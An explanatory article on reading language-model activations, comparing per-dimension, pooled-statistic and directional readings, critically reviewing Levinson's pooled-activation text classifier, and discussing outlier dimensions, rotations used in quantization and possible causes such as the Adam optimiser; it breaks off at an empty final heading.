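# Sparse autoencoders, pooled activation statistics and other ways to read a neural network's activations

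## What an activation vector is and three ways to read it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then change those numbers step by step until the last layer produces a prediction. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training, activations depend on the text. An activation vector is the list of activations at one layer for one token. A dimension is one position in these lists, such as the 17th.

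Nobody labels the dimensions of an activation vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so anyone who wants to know what the activations represent has to work it out after training. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a model's internal computations, has no settled way of doing this. One can examine each dimension separately, pool all the values while ignoring which dimension each came from, or look for directions that combine many dimensions. What each approach can find depends partly on which of the model's activations one examines.

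### What a transformer layer computes

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer then applies two blocks in turn. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer i as

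rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a the attention output, m the MLP output, and r₀ the embedding. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every token that could come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

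Neurons are in the MLP block rather than the residual stream. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. The neurons are the hidden units between the two matrices, and their activations are the numbers after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the same paper's arithmetic, the stream halfway up a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons below it as it has dimensions, and as many again above it, all of which have to communicate through the stream.

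### Why a dimension is not a neuron

A basis is the set of axes used to write down a vector. The two places also differ in whether those axes mean anything.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means the architecture gives no reason to expect dimension 17, for example, to mean more than any other direction in the same space. Suppose we multiply every vector in the stream by the same rotation matrix, then compensate by adjusting every weight matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it. Each dimension now holds a different number, but the model's predictions stay the same. The normalisation step in front of each block complicates this a little in some models.

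The same trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the result depends on the axes, training has an incentive to line up meaningful properties with individual neurons, though this isn't guaranteed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind and argue that it makes sense to ask whether an individual axis is interpretable only if it is a neuron.

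Some papers use these terms more loosely. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably, and even Arora and colleagues list a "neuron basis" for the residual stream among the options they compared, so readers have to check which numbers a study measured. The experiments on pooled values used the residual stream. The recent work in favour of single neurons, including the main results of Arora and colleagues, used MLP activations, and they suspect that the privileged basis is why these worked better than the MLP's output. Evidence that individual MLP neurons are meaningful does not show that individual dimensions of the residual stream are.

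### By dimension, by pool, by direction

Reading by dimension is the oldest of the three methods. A researcher picks one position in the vector, collects the texts that give it the largest values, and looks for what those texts have in common. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

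Reading by pooled values ignores the positions of the values and describes only their distribution, through its mean, its spread and its count of extreme values. In an early example, *Basic Facts About Language Model Internals* (2023), from the research company Conjecture, plotted a histogram of all the residual-stream values across a sequence in GPT-2-medium and found it nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) with outliers. Matt Levinson's *Beyond Gaussian* (2024) went further by fitting standard distributions to the pooled residual-stream values of six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. His follow-up, *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own* (2025), explicitly ignores dimension and treats each value in a vector as an independent draw from one distribution, which depends on the layer, the model and the class of input. Most of the evidence for this reading comes from Levinson's two forum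 posts, in which the largest model has about a billion parameters, while the other two readings have a large research literature. In the earlier post, Levinson does not foresee distributional analysis becoming a primary tool for interpretability.

Reading by direction can combine all the dimensions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each dimension, scaled so that their squares add up to one. You read a vector along a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. Reading a single dimension is the special case where one weight is one and the rest are zero. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. A researcher can find a direction by comparing labelled examples of a concept, or an algorithm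 can learn thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, as sparse autoencoders do.

### Features and superposition

Researchers hope to find features along directions in activation space, but "feature" is hard to define. For most purposes, it means a property of the input that a model represents, and researchers usually assume that the model represents it as a direction. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding might use a chemical structure no chemist has described. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues propose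 a definition that can be tested, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model behaves in relation to that concept.

Reading by dimension would be enough if every feature had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. For Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation also shifts the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

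According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The network must tolerate some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are then rarely active on the same input.

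Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network stores a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, which is 1 when only f₁ is present and −1 when only f₂ is. The code fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p², because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. A decoder that uses a ReLU recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. At p = 0.01 that is about 99 per cent, and both features are present in one input in 10,000 on average. The best linear decoder recovers only 50 per cent however rare the features become, so the scheme depends on a nonlinear decoder.

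Small networks do learn such arrangements in training. The 2022 toy models had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposites like the pair in the example above. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks, and for large language models superposition is still a hypothesis.

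If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, and studying one neuron alone, however carefully, will not separate them. This argument led the field to search for feature directions instead of asking what each dimension means, although results like those of Arora and colleagues have since renewed the argument for studying single neurons.

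Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than this history might suggest. If the directions of two features lie along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than dimensions, and rotating back restores the one-to-one match. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how neurons respond, and require that a single decoder can recover the features.

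### What survives a change of axes

A small example shows what rotation does to each reading. Let u = (3, 0, −1, 0) and v = (0, 3, 0, −1) be two activation vectors in a model with four dimensions. The table also gives both vectors after a 45-degree rotation in the plane of the first two dimensions.

| | u | v | u rotated | v rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | (3, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 3, 0, −1) | (2.12, 2.12, −1, 0) | (−2.12, 2.12, 0, −1) |
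| Dimension 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | −2.12 |
| Largest value | 3 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.25 |
| Length | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Before the rotation, u and v contain the same four numbers in a different order. They have the same pool, and so the same mean, maximum and histogram. They also have the same length (the square root of the sum of the squares, here √10). Yet their dot product is zero, which means they are at right angles. If one of them stood for French text and the other for anger, a pooled reading could not be used to distinguish the two.

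After the rotation, the two vectors have different pooled values. The mean of u rises to 0.81 and that of v falls to −0.25, although their lengths and the right angle between them are unchanged. A model with suitably adjusted weights would process the rotated vectors exactly as the original model processed u and v. Whether pooling can distinguish two vectors therefore depends on the axes, and the architecture doesn't fix the axes of the residual stream.

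Reordering a vector's dimensions generally leaves pooled statistics unchanged, but rotating the vector usually changes them. Length stays the same under both operations. It is the only property of a single vector that every rotation preserves, because some rotation carries any vector onto any other of equal length. The value in a given dimension can change under either operation. The value along a direction stays the same under both if the direction is reordered or rotated along with the vector. For example, u has the value 3 along (1, 0, 0, 0), and u rotated has the value 3 along (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0).

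Rotation has a large effect on a pool in real models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream dimensions. They treated each token's activation vector as a pool of samples and measured its kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. They reasoned that if the axes were arbitrary, each feature would lie along a random direction. The numbers in a random direction behave like Gaussian samples, and so does a sum of such directions, so the kurtosis should average 3. It was far from 3 in the model's own axes, but almost exactly 3 after they applied one fixed random rotation to the same vectors.

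The heavy tails in the original axes mean that training favoured some dimensions over others, even though the architecture does not, so a histogram of pooled residual-stream values does reflect something about the model. But what it reflects depends on the axes. In randomly chosen axes, the pooled values for a single token are close to a bell curve centred near zero, which shows almost nothing except its width, and that amounts to the length of the vector.

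## Classifying text from pooled activation values

The shape of a pool depends on the model's axes, but a trained model has the same axes for every text. If two texts produce differently shaped pools, the difference comes from the texts, so it might be possible to classify a text from its pool alone. Matt Levinson tried this in 2025, prompted by an earlier disagreement about what shape the pools have.

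### Gaussian, logistic or heavier

The researchers at Conjecture found the same nearly Gaussian shape after the attention blocks of layers 0 and 10 of GPT-2-medium. They attributed it to the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian. They had no explanation for the outliers, although setting them to zero greatly changed the model's prediction error.

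Several readers replied that the curves were not very Gaussian. One found that exponential decay fitted them well and a Gaussian did not. Another, drawing on unpublished work, said the tails fall off at a rate between e^(−x²), as in a Gaussian, and e^(−x), usually closer to e^(−x). This reader recommended the logistic distribution instead. The logistic is also bell-shaped and is easy to confuse with a Gaussian near the middle of a histogram, but its tails are much heavier. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 4,300 draws from a logistic and once in 1.7 million draws from a Gaussian.

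Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* accepted the correction and placed GPT-2's activations between the two distributions. It also tracked the Pythia models through training, using copies their developers had saved along the way. The models' residual-stream values started out roughly Gaussian and became logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 training steps. The outliers were too extreme to be draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, so the researchers suspected a separate cause.

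Levinson's first post, from November 2024, reports a larger test of this question. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 200 sentences for each of the 120 pairs of ten subjects (economics and American football, for example) and twelve attributes (such as an angry tone, all lower case, or Japanese), for a total of 24,000 sentences. Levinson ran them through three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, pooled the residual-stream values for each pair at each layer, and fitted several standard distributions to each pool.

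In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution and two close relatives (the generalised logistic and the hyperbolic secant) gave the best fit 85 per cent of the time. Student's t-distribution fitted best in 7.4 per cent of cases, and the generalised normal and "crystal ball" distributions together in 4.7 per cent. A t-distribution's tails get heavier as its degrees-of-freedom parameter falls, and its kurtosis is infinite when the parameter is above 2 and no higher than 4. Levinson's fits had values between 2 and 3.7.

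The results for GPT-2 were less uniform. The t-distribution fitted best in 37 per cent of cases and the logistic group in about 42 per cent, or 67 per cent of the remainder. Levinson's heading describes logistic distributions as dominant, which is fair for Pythia but overstated for GPT-2. These percentages also only compare the candidates with each other, so the best fit can still be poor. In the final layer of the smallest Pythia model, the values formed two symmetrical humps, which no bell-shaped curve can match.

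Researchers studying larger models have not agreed on one shape either. Most of this work is by engineers who want to store activations in fewer bits. A four-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so it helps to place them where the activations are. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, profiled 30 networks and found that a t-distribution fitted most of them better than a Gaussian. For the activations of the language models they list, the fitted degrees of freedom, averaged over layers, ranged from 1.67 (Mistral-7B) to 7.81 (ALBERT). A t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis as the logistic, 4.2, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, so these averages suggest heavier tails than the logistic has.

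The disagreement arises partly because people measure at different points in the model. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plotted activations from Llama-3-8B and found that the vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks were roughly Gaussian, while those inside the blocks were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. It also arises because some uses need a closer fit than others. *Expected Attention* (2025) approximates the vectors before the MLP as Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers, because that is close enough for shrinking the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens.

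A pool can also be heavy-tailed when none of its dimensions are. A commenter on the Conjecture post pointed out that a mixture of many Gaussians can look like a single fat-tailed curve with outliers. Suppose every dimension is Gaussian with mean zero, but nine in ten have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have a standard deviation of 3. The pool then has a kurtosis of 8.3, well above the Gaussian's 3. The t-distribution is also a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. The overall shape of a pool may therefore reflect little more than some dimensions varying more than others, which they would do whatever the text was about.

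### Small peaks in the tails

Levinson zoomed in on the histograms and found small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one. To locate them, Levinson smoothed each pool with a kernel density estimate, which replaces every value with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves up, and then ran a standard peak-finding routine. Its settings made it more likely to miss a real peak than to report a false one. The number of peaks on the right stayed fairly constant across layers, while the number on the left tended to fall in deeper layers. Levinson saw no isolated outliers of the kind Conjecture had described and took the apparent outliers to be these small peaks.

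Levinson judged by eye that Japanese sentences had clearer secondary peaks than the others in all the models, especially in early layers. The peaks might reflect separate computational channels for handling Japanese, according to the first post.

Peaks in general may have a simpler explanation. GPT-2-small has 768 dimensions, and if one of them stays near the same large value on every sentence, it produces a small peak far from the centre, containing one in 768 of the pooled values, or 0.13 per cent. Models do have such outlier dimensions. In the part of GPT-2-small's residual stream that Conjecture plotted, one dimension was strongly positive and another strongly negative, on every token and through successive layers. These would give one small peak on each side. Levinson did not keep track of which dimension each value came from when looking for peaks, so we cannot tell from the analysis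 whether a given peak comes from one dimension or many. This would be easy to check by labelling each value in a peak with its dimension and counting the labels.

### How the classifier works

*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated densities from activations by fitting Gaussian models at intermediate layers of three language models, to detect words anomalous in their context. Levinson's second post, *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, later used densities to sort sentences into the 120 categories from the first post, treating every value as an independent draw.

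Levinson kept 80 per cent of the sentences in each category for training and 20 per cent for testing, which comes to 160 and 40. For each model, layer and category, a kernel density estimate of the training values gives a curve p, whose height at x shows how common the value x is at that layer in sentences of that kind. The classifier then scores a test sentence against each combination of a subject s and an attribute a:

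score(s, a) = Σₗ Σᵢ log [ pₗ(xₗᵢ | s, a) + ε ]

Here xₗᵢ is the i-th value at layer l, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite where the density is zero. For each category, you look up how common each of the sentence's values is in that category, take the logarithms, and add them up over all values and layers. The prediction is the category with the highest total. Since the order of the values doesn't change the sum, the total doesn't depend on which dimension each value came from.

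Levinson also scored the subject and the attribute separately. If a lower-case sentence about American football is classified as lower-case economics, the attribute counts as correct and the subject as wrong.

Levinson does not say in either post whether the pool for a sentence contained the last token's vector, an average over tokens, or the vectors of all the tokens. Levinson does write that the method picks out tens of extreme values from "many hundreds of activation values per layer", which suggests a single vector per sentence, since the six models have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. The choice affects how to interpret the results, because a last-token vector would often be the vector for a full stop, while averaging would shrink any extreme value that occurs at only one token.

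A second version of the classifier used only the values in the small outer peaks. The number of these values varies by sentence, so Levinson took the mean of their log-likelihoods at each layer instead of the sum. A layer with three or fewer of these values received the minimum score, log ε.

### What it could predict

Levinson reports the results as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a category's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of the category's sentences that the classifier finds). It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing among ten equally common subjects would score about 0.1.

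Many subjects scored between 0.2 and 0.35, which is clearly better than chance but still poor. Each subject has 480 test sentences, 40 for each of the twelve attributes. With precision and recall both at 0.3, the classifier would recognise 144 of them, miss the other 336, and wrongly assign 336 sentences on other topics to that subject.

Levinson found much better scores for some attributes. In all six models, scores were very high for Japanese and moderately high for Spanish and for text in capitals, which behaved "almost like a language". Text in lower case was easier to predict than most other attributes, but its pattern was closer to that of ordinary English.

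In each model, the classifier also wrongly assigned sentences from many categories to the same handful of categories, which Levinson calls prediction sinks. These make the subject scores harder to interpret, because effective altruism and American football had the highest F1 of any subject, and Levinson notes that this is related to the sinks. A classifier that assigned every sentence to American football would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1 on that subject, for an F1 of 0.18, so 0.18 is a better benchmark for a sink than 0.1. The best scores still exceed 0.18, though by a smaller margin.

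The independence assumption probably contributes to errors like these. GPT-2-small has 12 layers of 768 dimensions, so if the classifier used one vector per layer, it would add up 9,216 logarithms for each category. Suppose the values in two categories are Gaussian with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first category and 1.05 in the second. If a sentence's values also have a standard deviation of 1.05, each one adds only 0.0025 on average to the log odds in favour of the second category. Over 9,216 values, this comes to odds of about seven billion to one.

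The odds are inaccurate because the classifier treats the values as independent, while each layer adds to the stream it receives and much of what is in one layer is still there in the next. Conjecture found that outliers in a small Pythia model had formed by the third or fourth block and kept roughly the same maximum size until the last few, so the classifier would count the same outlier again at almost every layer. It can still choose the right category with inaccurate odds, as long as that category ranks first. But a property that shifts many values together, such as the overall spread of a sentence's activations, will outweigh subtler evidence about the sentence's topic.

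The result Levinson considers most surprising is that, in four of the six models, using only the tail values raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. The full pool includes the tails, and an ideal classifier would not do worse with more data, so the improvement shows that adding the other values in this way made the classifier worse. This could happen because those values contain little information or because the formula counts their shared variation too many times, so the result doesn't establish that the tails hold most of the information. The sinks were also much weaker in the tails-only version, which suggests that they come mainly from the bulk of the values.

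In the other two models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, the tails-only version failed almost completely, and Levinson found no clear reason. Size alone does not explain the failure, because the method worked on GPT-2-small and GPT-2-medium, which have the same number of layers and dimensions as Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m respectively. The two-humped final layer in Pythia-160m might have interfered with the search for tails, but Levinson reports nothing similar for Pythia-410m. Because the tails-only version failed in a third of the models tested, the results are weak evidence for a claim about transformers in general.

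### Magnitude coding

*Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own* proposes a hypothesis called magnitude coding, based on the success of the tails-only version. Under this hypothesis, extreme values carry meaning "regardless of their position" in the activation vector. Levinson says the results hint at this, but that the extremes may just contain clues to the geometric structures in which the model stores information.

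The experiment shows that pooled extreme values contain some information about a text, but not whether the model uses that information or whether position is irrelevant to it.

Ignoring position doesn't show that position is irrelevant, because an extreme value can reveal which dimension it came from. Suppose only dimension 138 ever takes values near 50. A 50 in the pool must then have come from that dimension, even without a label. If the value is typically 50 for English and 40 for Japanese, the pooled classifier will pick up the difference, but the information is only in dimension 138. Pooling does hide where ordinary values came from, because hundreds of dimensions take similar ones. This may be one reason the extreme values were so useful to the classifier.

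The architecture gives the model little opportunity to use the magnitudes of activation values independently of their dimensions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a normalisation step before each block subtracts the mean of the vector's values and divides by their standard deviation. This removes both pooled statistics, so the block receives vectors with a standard mean and spread. An extreme value in any dimension does make the others smaller after the division, so magnitude has some effect regardless of dimension. After that, each weight in the block's matrices applies to a particular dimension, so the same extreme value has different effects in dimensions 17 and 18. A network could in principle learn neurons that respond to large values anywhere in the vector, but Levinson's posts contain no evidence of such neurons.

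The rotation test from the previous section also counts against the hypothesis. A suitably rotated copy of a model would make the same predictions with almost no extreme values, so the predictions cannot depend on values being extreme in themselves.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by swapping an extreme value in an activation vector with the value in another dimension, then letting the model continue. The swap would not change the pooled classifier's score, and if magnitude coding were right, it should not change the model's own predictions much either. Levinson only read activations and did not alter them. Conjecture observed that zeroing the outliers increases the prediction error, which shows that those values matter, but the error would also increase if the values were useful only because of their exact positions.

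There is better support for a weaker idea, that the size of an activation carries meaning once you know which neuron or direction it belongs to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) works out the range of values that an individual neuron takes for each of several concepts, then compares texts from the bottom, middle and top of the range. *CRANE* (2026) looks for neurons that a model needs for a particular language. It calculates the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance to the output over many inputs, and picks neurons with unusually heavy tails in the target language. DebugML, a machine-learning research site, describes how attention can amplify a slight skew in a given concept's activations from layer to layer until a few tokens stand far out from the rest. In all three cases, the tails are informative because the researcher knows which neuron or concept the values belong to.

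### Languages or tokens?

The classifier did best on Japanese, and Levinson suggests that models represent languages in structurally distinct ways. But tokenisation alone could explain the result.

GPT-2's tokeniser builds its vocabulary by merging byte sequences that were frequent in mostly English text. A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, and the tokeniser often splits it into two or three tokens. The model therefore receives a Japanese sentence largely as fragments of characters, which hardly ever occur in the English sentences. Capitals have a similar but milder effect, because many common words have their own token in lower case and break into several pieces in capitals. Spanish words also tend to break up more than English ones. But an angry tone or a childish style leaves most words and their tokens intact.

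This would explain the order of the scores, including the odd finding that capitals behave like a language. It would also fit the fact that the secondary peaks for Japanese were clearest in early layers, where an activation vector is still close to the token's embedding.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports similar evidence from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling the words in the inputs destroys the syntax but keeps most of the tokens. Largely the same MLP neurons and sparse-autoencoder features were associated with each language before and after shuffling, and their activation statistics barely changed. The paper concludes that these features mainly reflect token-level regularities. This makes the tokenisation account of Levinson's result more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the study examined individual neurons and features instead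 of pools. A more direct test would be to give the classifier Japanese written in Latin letters. It should still group these sentences with ordinary Japanese if it recognises the language, but not if it recognises unusual tokens.

Even if the explanation is purely linguistic, detecting Japanese is easy. A few lines of code could do it by checking for Japanese characters, without a language model, and could detect capitals in a similar way. The subject scores are more interesting because spelling doesn't reveal a text's topic so directly, but those scores were low.

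### What a comparison would need

Levinson did not train a linear probe (a linear classifier that keeps the dimensions separate) on the same sentences. Without one, we can't tell whether a subject F1 of 0.3 is close to the best achievable from these small models' activations or far below it.

The closest comparison is another experiment in the first post, run only on GPT-2-small. Levinson kept the individual dimensions and measured the cosine similarity between activation vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The experiment tested whether sentences that shared a subject had more similar vectors than sentences that shared an attribute. The differences in similarity shrank steadily through the layers. The attributes that most consistently made vectors either more or less similar were an angry tone, all lower case and a childish style. None of these is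 among the three attributes that the pooled classifier recognised best. The two experiments measure different things, so this contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if tone and style mainly change a vector's direction and have little effect on its pooled value.

Researchers who use linear probes sometimes treat pooled statistics as a confound to rule out. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained probes to detect how recently a model had encountered something in training. It also computed six statistics for each activation vector that ignore which dimension each value comes from: the length, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. It then compared a probe trained on examples balanced for such statistics with one trained on a random subset of the same size and another trained on all the data. If the balanced probe works as well as the random-subset probe, the probe does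 not rely on crude differences in the pooled values. The same design would suit Levinson's sentences, and it would also show whether the full density estimate adds anything to those six statistics.

### How much the order holds

Pooling discards the order of a vector's values. A vector with 768 distinct values can have them in 768! different orders, so specifying one takes log₂(768!) bits, or about 6,260, which is roughly eight bits per value. If a model stores each value as a 16-bit number, the whole vector can hold at most 12,288 bits, so pooling discards about half of its capacity. Identifying one of Levinson's 120 categories takes only 6.9 bits, far fewer than the remaining half can hold.

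These figures are upper limits because they assume that all orders are equally likely, which is far from true in a real model. An outlier dimension, for example, is extreme on almost every input, so its position in the order adds almost no information.

A count of bits also doesn't show which properties pooling loses, which is the bigger problem for anyone looking for features. A reading along a direction depends on which value is multiplied by which weight. Suppose a pool contains 768 values that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the direction's weights follow a bell curve too. If the values and weights are paired in order of size, largest with largest, the reading is close to the full length of the vector. If one order is reversed, the reading is close to minus that length. Other pairings give readings in between, and a random one usually gives a reading near zero. So the same pool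 is compatible with a feature that is strongly present, absent or strongly negative.

A pooled reading therefore cannot recover a feature's direction or measure how active the feature is. It can only detect side effects, such as when a kind of text makes a vector longer or pushes a few dimensions to unusual values. Japanese text seems to have these effects, while text about economics has them only weakly.

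Levinson's practical suggestion depends only on effects of this kind. The second post proposes that extreme values could add to a fuller analysis or serve as an anomaly detector that needs little computation. Such a detector would only have to flag unusual values, so nobody would need to work out what each dimension means. The first post suggests that, in detectors that model activations as mixtures of Gaussians, components with heavier tails might describe normal activations more efficiently and so make it easier to tell a harmless extreme from a real anomaly. Levinson has not tested an anomaly detector, and the classification results are an uncertain guide to how one would perform, because the categories that stood out most clearly were ones anybody could recognise from the text.

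## Why a few dimensions hold the extreme values

Pooling hides which dimensions the extreme values come from. In the transformers researchers have checked, most of the extremes in the residual stream come from the same few dimensions, whatever the text is about. If that also holds for the models Levinson used, the pooled tails may contain little more than the values of those few dimensions.

### The same dimensions on almost every input

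Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came across outlier dimensions while checking whether cosine similarity is a good way to compare activation vectors. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution, which they averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2-small, three of the 768 dimensions supplied 81 per cent of the average similarity in the eleventh layer and 97 per cent in the twelfth. In the last layer of XLNet, another language model, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

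*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the same dimensions of GPT-2-medium hold outliers at every token position and on every input, with the largest values at the first token. Other models showed the same pattern. *QUIK* (2023) cites earlier evidence that a layer's outlier dimensions stay the same across datasets, so engineers can identify them once from a small sample of text. Outlier dimensions form early in training, and *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that they are especially common in the residual stream.

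The extreme values persist from layer to layer, as Conjecture saw in Pythia, because a large value that one block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block subtracts it. In Pythia, these values shrink only in the last few blocks, just before the model turns the stream into a prediction.

### One large value among 768

Researchers usually measure outliers with kurtosis. For a vector with values xᵢ and mean μ,

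kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Some papers subtract 3 from the kurtosis so that a Gaussian scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis. Kurtosis raises each value's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so a single value can dominate the total.

Suppose a vector has 768 dimensions, of which 767 hold draws from a standard Gaussian and one holds the value 30. The squares add up to about 767 + 900 = 1,667, or 2.17 per dimension. The fourth powers add up to about 3 × 767 + 30⁴ = 812,301, or 1,058 per dimension. Dividing 1,058 by 2.17² gives a kurtosis of about 224, after a small correction for the mean, compared with about 3 if the last dimension were also Gaussian.

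A random rotation spreads the 30 over all the dimensions, typically contributing 30/√768, or about 1.1, to each. The rotated values look like draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.47. Their kurtosis is close to 3, and the largest is usually around 5. The rotation loses no information and leaves the vector's length at 40.8. Rotating the vector back recovers the 30, as does projecting it onto the rotated version of the original axis.

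Kaul and colleagues showed that, in the general case of one large outlier among Gaussian values, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis of d values cannot exceed about d, so kurtosis figures from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

Engineers use such rotations to store activations in fewer bits. If sixteen evenly spaced levels cover the range from −30 to 30, they are 4 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values round to the two levels closest to zero. After the rotation, the levels only have to cover about −5 to 5, so they can be 0.67 apart. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's activations and adjusts its weights to match, which removes the outliers without changing the output. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues tested QuaRot on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.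 The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was about 14,500 with plain 4-bit rounding and 16.6 with QuaRot.

### Anthropic's search for a cause

In a network with arbitrary axes, even a very large feature would be spread across many dimensions, like the rotated 30. Elhage and colleagues therefore asked in 2023 why real models concentrate large values in particular dimensions. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions went above 6 or below −6 at least once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This count doesn't show that all of them are extreme on every token. The kurtosis measurements are stronger evidence, because they show heavy tails within the vectors of individual tokens.

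LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each block, was one possible cause. It subtracts the mean and gives each dimension its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one scale for all dimensions. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

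Rounding error was another possible cause, but a test gave little support for it. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might do better if its large features had their own dimensions. But when the researchers rotated the trained model with the new normalisation, its loss changed less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

Rounding could still have mattered during training. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In one model all the blocks shared the same rotation, and in the other every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

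In the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared once the vectors were rotated into the axes the blocks shared. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained. So the outliers seem to build up when many layers compute in the same axes, and a model can learn equally well without them in its residual stream.

The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step using running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient. This makes what the model learns depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent changes them in the proportion 3 to 4, whichever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so the weights change in the proportion 1 to 1. If we rotate the axes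 so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes.

Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the strongest remaining suspect but said they had not conclusively shown that it was to blame.

### How much of it is Adam?

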